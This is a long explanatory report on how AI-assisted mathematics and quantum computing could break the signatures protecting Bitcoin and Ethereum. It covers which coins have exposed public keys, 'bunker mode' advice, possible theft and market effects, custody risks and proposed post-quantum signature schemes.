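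The two dangers also overlap, because better mathematics reduces the computing resources a quantum attack needs. Google's reduction from 9 million qubits to half a million came from research on algorithms and error correction. For factoring, Pappalardo and colleagues calculate that fifteen years of such research, together with better hardware designs, have cut the required product of qubits and running time by a factor of about 100,000. Babbush and colleagues report that researchers already use AI to search for better error-correcting codes. AI could therefore bring Q-day forward without finding a way to break Bitcoin on an ordinary computer, a possibility that Minfin's question does not cover.

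### Why post-quantum schemes could still fail

The name "post-quantum cryptography" can make these schemes sound safer than anyone has shown them to be. Their designers chose problems for which nobody knows an efficient quantum attack. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that trust in the schemes depends on the lack of such attacks, and they want researchers to put as much effort into attacking the new problems as they have into the old ones. Resistance to Shor's algorithm also does not protect them against a new method that runs on an ordinary computer.

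The attack that ended HAWK's candidacy, for example, didn't need a quantum computer. Anthropic estimated that it reduced the number of basic operations needed to break the middle version from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, and the largest version from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² (The Hacker News, 2026). Both remained out of reach, but breaking the middle version now took about four trillion times fewer operations.

The lattice schemes NIST has standardized matter more than HAWK, because governments and companies are already moving to them. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces signatures. Their security depends on problems similar to finding the grid point nearest a given location. In two dimensions anyone can do this by eye, but in several hundred dimensions no known method is fast enough, even on a quantum computer.

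In his reply to Drake on 7 October, Buterin warned about these schemes too. Chae reports him as saying that most people had until then expected elliptic curves to be broken while hash functions and lattices stayed safe. Buterin now saw a considerable chance that AI-driven mathematics would seriously damage the "concrete security" of lattices within two years, meaning the actual work needed to break the key sizes people use. His warning covered ML-DSA, which some developers see as a possible replacement for today's wallet signatures.

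### Anthropic's lattice results

A first test of Buterin's warning came on 30 November, when Anthropic published the lattice results that Hoskinson had hinted at. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Several of its members had had the results since 16 November. The assessment describes the main result as a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, the kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. These lattices have a repeating algebraic pattern that makes the schemes more efficient, and the new algorithm exploits that pattern.

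The result concerns how the computation needed for an attack grows as the lattices get larger. If designers scaled up the standards in one particular way, their resistance to quantum computers would increase much more slowly than experts had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead reach higher security levels by adding more components of a fixed size. At the sizes people use, the new attack also needs far more computation than the older ones, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. The panel used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. Against the smallest versions of the two standards, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

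CIRG concluded that the attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards". *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic also saw no real-world risk to today's security. Buterin's prediction has not come true so far, because the concrete security of the standards is unchanged. His two years run until October 2028, and CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but it does not yet know whether the improvements will make the standards any easier to break.

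Anthropic also tried and failed to find a better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, or a better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern. Other results in the release strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG counts all this as meaningful support for schemes that use unstructured lattices. Valsorda is somewhat reassured about ML-KEM and ML-DSA because AI companies are examining them and this was the best attack they found.

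If a strong AI model searches for an attack on a system and finds none, that can restore some of the confidence that OpenAI's October release took away. The more effort that went into the search, the more confidence it can restore. CIRG has asked AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort the companies spent on each.

In a footnote to its assessment, the panel mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time. They use OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve. CIRG does not suggest that the attacks endanger the standards, but they show that a result in pure mathematics can weaken the theoretical case for a post-quantum scheme without any quantum computer.

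The panel still recommends moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break the systems now in use. It encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematical problems, to limit the damage if one scheme is broken. It also wants NIST to standardise a wider range of designs, even if some are less efficient.

On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to those standards, starting with the most critical systems. It also called for an urgent review of existing projections, because AI is giving researchers steadily more powerful tools for analysing cryptography.

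## Which coins are exposed and whether moving them helps

Bitcoin owners can't follow NIST's advice on their own, because a wallet can use only signature types that the network accepts. They can, however, keep their public keys hidden. A mathematical break and a quantum attack both start from a public key, and the keys for about two-thirds of all bitcoins have not yet appeared on the ledger.

### How a public key becomes visible

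Each ledger entry contains the condition for spending it, which wallets have written in several formats. One of the oldest, P2PK ("pay to public key"), puts the public key itself in the entry. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, and other early miners received their rewards in this format in 2009 and 2010. Most later formats put a hash there instead. The first characters of an address usually show which format it uses.

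| Format | Address begins with | What the ledger shows before the first spend |
|---|---|---|
| P2PK | no address of its own | The public key |
| Bare multisig (P2MS), for coins that several keys control together | no address of its own | All the public keys |
| P2PKH | 1 | A hash of the public key |
| P2SH | 3 | A hash of the spending conditions |
| P2WPKH and P2WSH | bc1q | A hash of the public key or of the spending conditions |
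| Taproot (P2TR) | bc1p | A public key |

Taproot, the newest of these formats, has been in use since 2021. It improves privacy and efficiency, but it exposes a public key from the start, as P2PK does. Anyone who moved savings from an older hashed address to a Taproot one lost the hash's protection.

The hashed formats hide the public key only until the first spend, when the wallet has to publish it so that the network can check the signature. The key then stays on the ledger permanently. This does no harm if the address is left empty, but any coins that remain there or arrive later are exposed.

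Suppose a charity prints one address on its leaflets and receives ten donations of one bitcoin each. The ledger now has ten entries under the same key and shows only the hash of that key. Spending one entry reveals the key itself, which exposes the other nine and any later donations to that address. Change can cause the same problem. A wallet has to spend an entry whole, so if it pays 0.3 of a bitcoin from a one-bitcoin entry, it sends the remaining 0.7 back to its owner. Most modern wallets send that change to a new address, but some return it to the old one.

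Ethereum users often keep one address for years, as they would a bank account. The first transaction sent from an address reveals its public key, so almost any ordinary account in regular use is exposed.

### How many bitcoins are exposed

The most detailed public count comes from *Measuring Bitcoin's Quantum-Exposed Supply*, published in May by the blockchain analytics firm Glassnode. It treats a coin as exposed if the ledger already shows the public key needed to spend it. On that definition, 6.04 million coins were exposed, or 30.2% of all bitcoins issued. By October the count was 6.26 million, over 31%. About 4.33 million of those were exposed through address reuse and 1.94 million through their format. Exchanges held nearly 1.8 million of the exposed coins, equal to 57% of all exchange balances.

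The dollar value of the 6.26 million coins depends heavily on the day. EconoTimes' *Dormant Bitcoin Address Moves About 4,000 BTC Worth $236 Million* (2026), from early on 3 December, implies a price of about $59,000, which made the coins worth about $369 billion. A day later, CoinLab's *Satoshi-era bitcoin moves hit at least 2,350 BTC in a day* (2026) showed a price of about $51,500, which made them worth about $322 billion. Each $10,000 change in the price changes the total by about $63 billion.

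Other analysts get different totals from the same public ledger. EconoTimes' *About 6.9 Million Bitcoin Are Held at Addresses With Exposed Public Keys* (2026) also cites an estimate of about 6 million from the investment firm Bernstein. Some of the disagreement comes from coins that several keys control together. The first version of the working paper *Quantum sunset economics* (2026) put exposure at 25.3% of supply. Adding reused P2SH and P2WSH addresses, which hide a set of spending conditions behind the hash, later raised the figure to 35.3%, an increase of almost two million coins. An analyst could reasonably include or exclude these coins, since a thief might need to recover two or three private keys to take them.

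Exposure varies widely between companies that hold coins for other people. In May, Glassnode found that only 5% of the Coinbase balances it could identify were exposed, compared with 85% at Binance and 100% at Bitfinex. Fidelity and Cash App were near 2%, Grayscale was at about 50%, and Robinhood and WisdomTree were at 100%. The governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and El Salvador had no exposed coins. Glassnode warns against using these figures to rank companies by safety, and a firm with every key exposed may still have excellent security otherwise. But the figures show that low exposure is practical for a very large custodian. Even so, the share of exchange coins with hidden keys fell from about 55% in 2018 to about 45% in May.

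### Bunker mode step by step

Drake's proposal is mostly old advice. Wise points out that in 2008 Nakamoto recommended using a new key pair for every transaction to protect privacy. Drake wanted the whole industry to follow that advice strictly, in roughly this order.

1. The largest and most professional holders go first, to set an example. Drake named Binance, Bitbank, Robinhood, Bitfinex and Tether as companies that could improve their long-term storage. He also recommended a public list of exposed Bitcoin addresses kept by Project Eleven, a company that works on quantum threats to crypto.
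2. Each holder creates a wallet that has never signed a transaction and moves most of its funds there. On Bitcoin the address has to use one of the hashed formats, because a new Taproot address would be exposed on arrival.
3. The holder then leaves the coins alone except in an emergency.
4. If the holder does have to spend, everything left over goes to another never-used wallet, ideally in the same block as the payment.
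5. The coins stay in the bunker until the network has signatures that can withstand the new attacks.

On Bitcoin, the fourth step can be a single transaction that spends all the coins at the old address, sending part to the payee and the rest to the new address. On Ethereum, the payment and the transfer of the remainder are normally two transactions from the same account, so it matters that they land in the same block.

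The companies Drake named were sensible places to start. Three of them appear in Glassnode's May figures, all with at least 85% of their coins exposed. A big custodian can also reduce exposure substantially at once, because one storage address may hold tens of thousands of coins.

Drake repeatedly told people not to rush. According to FintecDaily, he warned that a botched transfer could be a bigger risk than the hypothetical attack, and that his advice didn't suit every wallet or address format. Buterin had also advised against rushing. Their caution makes sense because people often lose coins through ordinary mistakes. An owner in a hurry may copy the wrong address, fail to back up the new private key or download a fake wallet app.

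Bunker mode also interferes with a common precaution. Before moving a large sum to a new wallet, a careful owner sends it a small amount and spends some of it to check that the backup works. That test would publish the new address's public key, making the address unsuitable for bunker mode. The owner can get the same assurance by restoring the wallet from its backup and signing a test message that never leaves the device, but this takes more skill, and frightened people tend to skip steps like this.

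### When a new address is not enough

Zach Herbert, who runs the wallet maker Foundation, objected that a new address may not hide the public key from someone who already has the owner's extended public key, or xpub. A wallet app can use the xpub to compute all of an account's public keys, including those for unused addresses.

The small curve from earlier shows how. Alice's private key was 13 and her public key was 13G, or (16, 4). Suppose her xpub contains that public key and a recipe that gives a number for each new address, and that the number for her next address is 4. Anyone with the xpub can add 4G, which is (3, 1), to (16, 4) and get (6, 14), the public key of the new address. Alice's wallet gets the matching private key by adding 4 to 13, which makes 17. The ledger still shows only a hash of (6, 14), but the hash doesn't hide the public key from a thief who has the xpub.

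BIP 32, the technical standard for these keys, warns of a second weakness in the design. Someone who has the xpub and learns one of the ordinary private keys under it can work out the others. In the example, a person who knew the 17 could subtract the 4. A thief who had the xpub and needed a week to break one key could therefore empty the whole account after that week.

Many people have shared an xpub without thinking of it as a secret. Wallet apps often send it to the company's server to look up the balance, and tax programs and portfolio trackers also ask for it. It doesn't appear on the ledger, though, so a thief would have to steal it from one of these companies or buy it from someone who had stolen it. Herbert's objection applies fully to owners whose xpub has leaked. Their remedy is to create a completely new wallet, rather than a new address in the old one, and keep its xpub private.

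A different problem, raised by the Dragonfly investor Qureshi, is that the coins are protected only until their owner spends them. A payment normally waits about ten minutes for the next block, and anyone can see its public key during the wait. A thief who could recover the private key in that time could sign a rival payment from the same entry and offer miners a higher fee to include it instead.

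How serious this is depends on the speed of the attack. Drake defined a break as recovering a private key in about a week. By then the network would have added about a thousand blocks on top of the payment, and the thief would have the key to an empty address. An owner who always moved the remainder to a new address could therefore keep spending fairly safely. To catch a payment in ten minutes, the thief would need a method about a thousand times faster, or a thousand times the computing power if speed rises in proportion to it. Google estimates that a quantum computer would need 9 to 12 minutes once the public key appears, which is fast enough for Qureshi's objection to be decisive.

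Eli Ben-Sasson, a cryptographer who co-founded the blockchain company StarkWare, pointed out that users would need new wallets before they could spend again. Drake had conceded much of this when he wrote, "Exiting bunker mode safely will require post-AI cryptography", which Bitcoin doesn't yet have. People who move their coins now would have to move them again after the network had agreed on new signatures and wallet makers had built the software. Someone saving for retirement could tolerate that. An exchange pays out withdrawals all day, so it could put most of its reserves in a bunker but would have to leave a working balance outside.

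### Who gains and who doesn't

Exchanges and other custodians that reuse addresses have the most to gain from moving their coins to fresh ones, because they hold large sums behind few keys. They also have staff whose job is to move coins. The exposure from reuse is entirely avoidable. Jones (2026), in *Bitcoin Quantum Risk*, quotes Glassnode's statement that "Moving those coins to a fresh address ends this exposure", and adds that a fresh address doesn't guarantee protection against every future attack. Customers of an exchange can't move the coins to a fresh address themselves unless they withdraw them and take on the risk of looking after a private key.

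Early miners who still have their keys and people with savings at Taproot addresses would also gain from moving their coins, because no amount of care can protect those coins at their present addresses. But there are probably many early coins whose private keys nobody has any more, so they can't be moved. They will stay exposed unless the network changes its rules to freeze them.

Most holders would gain nothing by moving their coins. In October, nearly 69% of bitcoins were at addresses whose public keys had never appeared on the ledger. Moving coins from one such address to another only adds a chance of error, unless the owner has shared an extended public key (xpub). A hidden key also doesn't protect anyone from a fall in the price if thieves take other people's coins.

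Small savers with exposed coins have a reason to move them but little reason to hurry. Wise reports that Drake thanked Nakamoto for leaving such large and visible holdings, since they might shield smaller investors from the first wave of attacks. That is plausible for someone with half a bitcoin but less convincing for an exchange. Early mining rewards came in batches of 50 coins, and each batch usually has its own key, so a thief who needed a week per key would get about $2.6 million a week at the 4 December price. A storage address at a large exchange could hold hundreds of times as much, and would be the better target even if the thief had to recover several keys.

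### Did anyone move their coins?

The number of exposed coins rose from 6.26 million to 7.12 million, or 35.4% of supply, in Glassnode's update of 10 November. It should have fallen if large holders had taken Drake's advice in October. Jones reports that coins exposed through reuse now made up 25.8% of supply, or roughly 5.2 million coins, including about 2.3 million on exchanges, or 11.6% of supply. The number exposed through their format had hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase came from reuse, and more than half of it from exchanges.

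The rise could come from a single large storage address rather than from thousands of careless holders, because the first withdrawal from such an address would expose everything left in it. EconoTimes' *Monthly Bitcoin Measure Tracks Supply With Visible Public Keys* (2026) also notes that Glassnode's categories can change when Glassnode updates its guesses about which addresses share an owner. Such an update could easily move coins from "other" to "exchange", but it is less likely to explain the higher total, because a public key is visible or hidden regardless of who owns it. Some holders may well have moved coins to new addresses in October, but too few to show up in the total.

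Very old coins began to move in December, hours after the US National Security Agency issued its advisory. CoinLab reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted 27 transactions on 3 December that spent 1,350 bitcoins of mining rewards untouched since before 2011. That was more such transactions than on any day in the previous two years. All 27 moved coins from P2PK outputs, which show the public key, to P2WSH outputs, which hide the spending conditions behind a hash. According to data from Whale Alert, a service that tracks large transfers, at least 2,350 coins moved that day from addresses dormant since 2009 or 2010.

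Other holders also moved coins. An address that had sent nothing since February 2019 transferred about 4,000 bitcoins. Because it had spent before, its public key was already on the ledger. EconoTimes reports that about 70 of the coins went to an address labelled as belonging to the exchange Kraken, perhaps for sale, and the rest to three newly created addresses. Twenty One Capital, a company that holds bitcoin as its main asset, said it was moving about 88 coins to reduce its exposure to quantum attacks, and that the rest of its holdings were already at addresses whose public keys had not been revealed. By 5 December nearly 28,000 bitcoins dormant for at least seven years had changed address, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Old Bitcoin Wallets Move $1.2 Billion, Rattling Crypto Market* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Kairos Research, the source of the figure, called the new wallets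 better protected.

Old coins also move for other reasons. In the past, owners have mostly moved them to take profits when the price was rising. Galaxy's *Charts of the Week* (2026) shows these moves clustering in the rallies of 2017, 2021 and 2024–25, and had 2026 on course for less than half of 2025's volume. A lawsuit gave some owners another motive this year. PYMNTS's *Dormant Crypto Wallets Begin Moving Millions in Bitcoin* describes a New York case in which a plaintiff called "Noah Doe" claims the coins in 39,069 dormant addresses under the state's lost-property law. The owner of one of those addresses, untouched since March 2011, moved 35.55 bitcoins after the case began, presumably to show that the coins weren't lost.

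Neither reason fits the first days of December well, because the price was falling sharply and the lawsuit had been running for months. The 27 transfers from P2PK to P2WSH are the clearest case, because they moved coins from outputs that show the public key to outputs that hide it until the coins are spent. They may all be the work of one person, though, since the ledger doesn't show who owns the coins.

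Owners reacting to the news are a more likely explanation for the 27 transfers than a thief who had secretly recovered the private keys. EconoTimes knew of no reported thefts as of 4 December, and a thief would have had no reason to wait for an NSA advisory. But a thief could have made the same transfers, and an owner who had ignored the coins for sixteen years might not notice. This may be one reason the transfers worried traders instead of reassuring them.

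Even if all 28,000 coins had been exposed before they moved, the transfers would have reduced the November total by only about 0.4%. Exchanges accounted for more than eighty times that share of the total.

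## What a break would mean for holders

If somebody found a mathematical break, thieves could steal coins. The price would probably fall, which would also hurt owners whose coins had not been stolen. Owners might also be unable to sell or spend their coins for a while because exchanges had stopped withdrawals or developers were changing the network. Bunker mode protects only against theft.

One bitcoin was worth about $51,500 at the 4 December price. If its owner held it at an address whose public key had never appeared on the ledger, a thief working only from the ledger could not take it. But if thefts elsewhere cut the price by 80%, it would be worth about $10,300. To sell while the price was falling, the owner would need an exchange that was still accepting deposits and paying out.

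Bitcoin has fallen almost that far with its cryptography intact. In a June 2026 prospectus, iShares, the fund brand of asset manager BlackRock, gives a peak of $67,734 and a low of $15,632 for the 2021–22 cycle, a drop of 77%. Buyers came back after that crash because the network still worked. They would have less reason to come back after a confirmed break, at least until new signatures were in place.

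The price could also fall before anyone stole any coins. Lee Reiners, a lecturing fellow at Duke, makes this argument about quantum computers in *Why Financial Regulators Need a Plan for Quantum-Vulnerable Digital Assets* (2026). If investors value coins on the assumption that the danger is decades away, good evidence that it is close will make them revalue the coins at once. Lenders would then demand more collateral from people who had borrowed against their coins, and sell the coins of those who couldn't provide it, which would push the price down further. The same could happen after a mathematical break, perhaps faster, because a mathematical break doesn't require a new machine whose construction investors could follow.

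### Quiet theft and mass theft

Roberts reports an argument from TBPN, an online talk show about technology, that someone with a working method of stealing bitcoin would do better to make a series of small thefts that didn't reveal the method. A huge theft would probably destroy the value of the stolen coins.

A thief would have an incentive to take fewer coins and sell them gradually. Suppose a thief took 100,000 bitcoins, worth $5.15 billion at the 4 December price, but the news drove the price down by 90% before the thief could sell any. The coins would then fetch $515 million. Selling 10,000 coins gradually at the full price would bring in the same amount, and the thief could go on stealing afterwards.

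Dragonfly investor Haseeb Qureshi argued that even coins at a safe address would become worthless if thieves were taking and dumping everyone else's. This was his main objection to bunker mode, which he compared to stockpiling supplies for the end of the world. He made the argument in his October essay, translated into Chinese as *Dragonfly：AI 或加速密码学风险，区块链需要提前设计恢复模式* (hosseeb, 2026).

TBPN described a thief who is the only person with the method and can safely wait, while in Qureshi's worst case anyone can work out anyone else's private key. Waiting becomes risky once a second group has the method, because that group may take the coins the first thief leaves. Rival AI models can reach the same result soon after each other, so a thief could not count on being alone for long. A period of quiet theft followed by a rush seems more likely than either scenario alone.

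Stone quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya imagining a thief who uses AI to break into Nakamoto's wallet, then plans to "drain the wallet and then go short and then tell people". Going short means placing a bet that pays out when the price falls, so the thief could profit without selling any of the stolen coins. This would be hard to do on a large scale. The thief would need a trading firm that was willing to take the other side of the bet and could still pay after the crash, and investigators would look first at whoever had made an enormous bet just before the announcement.

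Holders would hear about Palihapitiya's thief immediately, since the plan depends on publicity. They would probably learn of a mass theft within hours, because the ledger is public and many owners would complain at once. Quiet theft could go on for months, because each victim would see an ordinary payment that they hadn't made and would probably blame a fake app, a virus or a copied backup, which are much more common causes. The best evidence would come from owners who had kept their private keys offline and could rule out those causes, but it would take several such cases before anyone suspected that the mathematics had been broken.

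The lack of reported thefts is therefore strong evidence that many people don't have a method, but only weak evidence that a single careful thief doesn't. Such a thief would also be a problem for Qureshi's own proposal, an emergency switch for moving a network to backup signatures, because nobody will use the switch until someone notices the break.

### Why banks can undo a theft

A bank keeps its own ledger and knows who its customers are. If a criminal forges a customer's instructions, the bank can cancel the entry, ask the receiving bank to freeze the money and give the customer new login details. Sometimes the criminal has already withdrawn the cash, and the bank must then determine who takes the loss, either under the law or by its own decision. The customer can still prove ownership of the account with a passport and years of records that don't depend on the broken cryptography. Qureshi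 says that banks in general can check everyone's identity again and switch to a new standard.

A signature is the only evidence on a blockchain that the owner authorized a payment. Even if every Bitcoin user agreed to return stolen coins, they would have to decide which payments were thefts. A seller who regretted a genuine payment could claim to be a victim and sign a message with the right private key as support, but a thief could sign one too. In Qureshi's worst case, the ledger becomes a graffiti wall and everyone has to start again.

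Blockchain users have occasionally reversed a theft. In 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, from an investment fund called The DAO. Most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether to where investors could reclaim it, and a minority who objected kept using the old ledger as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. The reversal was possible because the stolen ether had come from one known source and was still in identifiable accounts. Thefts from thousands of unrelated wallets would have no single source and would be hard to separate from genuine payments.

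Some tokens are easier to rescue because a company controls them. The issuers of stablecoins, tokens meant to stay worth one dollar, can often freeze or cancel tokens and issue replacements. But the administrative keys they use to do this also rely on signatures. Reiners reports that Google's researchers consider these keys potentially more attractive targets than individual wallets, because one key can control much more money.

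### Own wallet, exchange or fund

Bitcoin wallet owners, exchange customers and bitcoin fund shareholders would all lose money if the price fell. They differ in who would have to protect the coins and in what they could do during a crisis.

| How someone holds bitcoin | Who has the private keys | Who bears a theft | What might prevent a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own wallet | The owner | The owner | Exchanges refusing deposits, or a halted network |
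| Exchange account | The exchange | The exchange, then its customers if it can't pay | Suspended trading or withdrawals |
| Exchange-traded fund | A custodian hired by the fund | The fund's shareholders, in most cases | A closed or suspended stock market |

People with their own wallets can move their coins at any hour without asking anyone. But if a thief works out the private key of even a careful owner, that owner has nobody to claim against, because no company has broken a promise to them.

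A customer who keeps bitcoin on an exchange has a claim on the exchange for that amount. A well-funded exchange would probably use its own money to replace coins lost in a small theft. When thieves took about 120,000 bitcoins from Bitfinex in 2016, the exchange couldn't cover the loss and cut every customer's balance by 36%, including the balances of customers who had owned no bitcoin. It gave them tokens in return, which it later bought back. A general break could hit several exchanges in the same week, when few investors would want to lend to any of them. American deposit insurance, which protects savings when a bank fails, does not cover cryptocurrency.

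Even a customer whose exchange lost nothing might be unable to withdraw coins. Reiners thinks exchanges and custodians could suspend withdrawals to protect customers' assets. That would be sensible during an attack, but customers can't easily tell whether a suspension is protective or a sign of insolvency. FTX, then one of the largest exchanges, stopped withdrawals in November 2022 amid rumours that it was short of money, and filed for bankruptcy shortly afterwards. Customers would remember that, and those at exchanges that still allowed withdrawals would have a reason to withdraw immediately.

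Customers' rights after a theft depend on their contract with the exchange and on local bankruptcy law. If the price of bitcoin crashed, an exchange that had promised to return the same number of bitcoins could do so and still leave customers much poorer. Keeping the promise might even cost the exchange less than before the crash, because it could buy replacement coins at the lower price.

The bitcoin funds are more explicit about cryptographic failure. The June prospectus is for a small iShares fund that earns income from options and holds both bitcoin and shares in IBIT, BlackRock's much larger bitcoin fund. It warns that "developments in mathematics" could make Bitcoin's cryptography ineffective, and names algebraic geometry as well as quantum computing. Elliptic curves belong to algebraic geometry, so BlackRock had described a risk close to the one Drake posted about four months later.

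That does not mean BlackRock thought a break was likely, because lawyers put almost anything that could hurt investors into these documents. The same chapter covers the electricity used by miners and trade restrictions on their machines. DL News' *BlackRock beefs up quantum computing threat warnings to Bitcoin investors* reported in 2025, well before OpenAI's release, that the company had significantly expanded the quantum section of IBIT's prospectus.

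Under the June prospectus, the companies that run the fund are not liable for bitcoin lost while a custodian holds it, unless they acted with gross negligence, bad faith or something similar. Failing to foresee a mathematical discovery that surprised every cryptographer would hardly count. 21Shares, which offers a competing fund with the investment firm ARK, states that the fund's shares are not obligations of the companies behind it and that investors could lose everything. Shareholders in either fund would therefore bear most or all of the loss, unless the fund could recover something from its custodian.

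They also depend on that custodian's precautions. Coinbase Custody holds IBIT's bitcoin, and a security threat to the fund's account there could halt the fund, according to the risk warnings collected in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. It is somewhat reassuring that Coinbase had unusually few exposed coins when Glassnode checked in May.

iShares lets only approved brokers exchange IBIT shares for bitcoin or its cash value, in blocks of 40,000. Other investors in the fund have to sell their shares on the stock market. Bitcoin trades all weekend, so if news of a break came on a Friday night, a wallet owner could sell at once, while a fund investor would normally have to wait until Monday. The smaller fund can also suspend redemptions after a hack, a serious bug or a split in the Bitcoin network. Its shares might still trade during a suspension, but nothing would keep their price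 close to the value of the bitcoin behind them.

If Bitcoin users disagreed about how to replace the signatures, the ledger might split in two, as Ethereum's did in 2016. People who held bitcoin in their own wallets would then have coins on both ledgers. Fund shareholders would keep only the coins on the ledger that the fund treated as Bitcoin, because the June prospectus commits the fund to permanently abandoning any new asset it receives through a split.

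### Damage beyond the wallets

Taylor Monahan, a security researcher known for tracing thefts from crypto wallets, objected that a general failure of elliptic curves would damage far more than crypto. The same kind of mathematics helps protect website connections, encrypted messages, electronic passports and remote access to cloud computers. Someone who sold all their bitcoin and put the money in a bank would still rely on it whenever they logged in.

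Monahan was right about the scale, but Qureshi replied that the rest of the world could recover. A website can install new software and obtain a new certificate, the digital document that proves its identity, without asking every other website to agree. Educated Guesswork, a blog about internet security, similarly says that a quantum computer arriving before the web is ready would be an emergency, but not a hopeless one. Recovery would be incomplete, because messages that someone had already recorded would stay compromised. But crypto would particularly appeal to criminals who want money they can keep, and Roberts thinks irreversible payments would make Bitcoin and Ethereum prime targets.

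Some people who don't own crypto directly would also lose money. Some retirement accounts include bitcoin funds, and stablecoin issuers keep reserves in bank deposits and US government debt, which they would have to withdraw or sell if many holders redeemed their coins at once. Hudson Institute's *Can Crypto Still Save the World* estimates that a quantum attack on crypto would cause $1.8 trillion in direct losses and another $1.4 trillion in indirect effects. All bitcoins together were worth only about $1 trillion at the 4 December price, so the estimate must assume higher prices, large losses in other assets, or both.

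Eli Ben-Sasson, the StarkWare co-founder, warned that other parts of Ethereum would fail along with its wallet signatures. His company's main technology relies on hash functions instead of elliptic curves, so he has a commercial interest in the point, but Babbush and colleagues also identify wider risks to blockchains with advanced features. Three of those features matter to Ethereum:

- Smart contracts are programs on the blockchain that hold and move money. Many have an administrator who can change them, and a thief with the administrator's private key could empty a contract used by thousands of people.
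- Proof of stake is the system by which Ethereum agrees on new blocks. Validators, who lock up ether as a deposit, vote with digital signatures. Someone who could forge enough votes might disrupt the ledger itself, including the record of coins in perfectly hidden wallets.
- Data availability sampling lets a computer check that somebody has published a large batch of data by downloading a few small pieces. Ethereum uses it to support cheaper networks built on top of the main one, and the check relies on elliptic curves.

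Forged signatures would threaten Bitcoin's block production less than Ethereum's because Bitcoin miners compete by computing hashes. The network could keep producing blocks even if every signature could be forged, although many of those blocks might contain thefts. Ethereum's validators sign their votes using a different curve from the one that protects its wallets. A method that broke only the wallet curve would leave the voting intact. Breaking only the validators' curve could disrupt the network, but it wouldn't reveal the private key to an ordinary wallet.

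## Replacing the signatures on Bitcoin and Ethereum

To survive a break, a blockchain needs a different kind of signature, and its users have to move their coins to it before thieves can forge the old kind. By early December 2026, neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum had made the change. Bitcoin had two main draft proposals, but neither included a new signature. Ethereum's researchers had decided to rely on hash functions, and Justin Drake had set 2029 as the completion date.

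### How large the new signatures are

An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers, like the (9, 6) in the small-curve example. On Bitcoin's curve, each number takes 32 bytes, so the pair takes 64 bytes, plus a few for packaging. The replacements are much larger. Spark's online guide *BIP-360 (Pay-to-Quantum-Resistant-Hash)* gives roughly 666 bytes for Falcon, a compact post-quantum signature, and over 7,800 for SPHINCS+, which uses only hash functions.

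Falcon relies on lattices, so Buterin's doubts about lattice schemes apply to it. Hash-based signatures avoid that problem but usually take up more space. The simplest kind, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport devised in the 1970s, shows why. Suppose a transaction's hash is only three binary digits long. For each digit, Alice's wallet generates two secret numbers, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hashes of all six as her public key. If the transaction hashes to 101, she signs by revealing the "1" secret for the first digit, the "0" secret for the second and the "1" secret for the third. Anyone can hash those three numbers and compare the hashes with her public key. A thief who wants to sign a payment that hashes to 100 needs the "0" secret for the third digit, but has only its hash.

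A real hash has 256 digits, so Alice would reveal 256 secrets of 32 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes. She could use the key only once, because a second signature would reveal more of the secrets and a thief could combine them to sign something else. SPHINCS+ links a huge number of limited-use keys in a tree, so that one public key can verify as many signatures as its owner is likely to need.

In *Ethereum's quantum plan Before Q-Day with Justin Drake* (2025), an interview with the podcast Bankless, Drake estimated that a plain swap would cut Bitcoin from about 3 transactions a second to 0.3. This tenfold drop is close to the ratio between a 666-byte signature and a 64-byte one. The drop would be smaller under Bitcoin's rules, which limit a block to 4 million units and count each byte of signature data as one unit and every other byte as four. In most payments, signature data includes the public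 key. A simple payment that spends one ledger entry and creates two currently uses about 560 units. With Falcon it would use about 2,020, and more than half of the increase would come from Falcon's larger public keys.

| Signature | What it relies on | Signature size | Public key size | Simple payments that fit in a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes plus packaging | 33 bytes | About 7,100 |
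| Falcon-512 | Lattices | 666 bytes | 897 bytes | About 2,000 |
| SPHINCS+ (smallest version) | Hash functions | 7,856 bytes | 32 bytes | About 480 |

On these figures, Falcon would cut capacity for simple payments to a little over a quarter of today's level. Capacity for payments that combine many small entries would fall about sixfold, because each entry needs its own signature. Drake's figure of 0.3 transactions a second is therefore somewhat pessimistic for Falcon but optimistic for SPHINCS+, which would cut capacity fifteenfold, to about 0.2 transactions a second.

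Developers could make room by allowing larger blocks, but every computer on the network would then have to download and store more. Bitcoin users have fought over block size before, and in 2017 the losing side started a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash.

### BIP-360: an address that can take a new signature

A change to Bitcoin usually starts as a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal (BIP), a public document that anyone can write. *BIP 360* (Beast, Heilman and Foxen Duke, 2024) proposes a new address format called Pay-to-Merkle-Root (P2MR), which is Taproot with one part removed.

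The owner of coins at a Taproot address can spend them in two ways: by signing with the private key that matches the public key shown in the address, or by revealing one of several scripts. These scripts are short sets of spending conditions that the owner chose in advance and that the address hides behind hashes. P2MR removes the first way, so the ledger no longer shows a public key.

Suppose Alice's P2MR address has two scripts, one requiring an ordinary signature and the other a post-quantum signature that Bitcoin might accept one day. Her wallet hashes each script, then hashes the two results together. The ledger shows only the final 32-byte hash, called the Merkle root. To spend with the first script, Alice reveals that script, her signature and the hash of the second script. The network repeats the hashing and checks that it gets the same root, without learning the contents of the second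 script.

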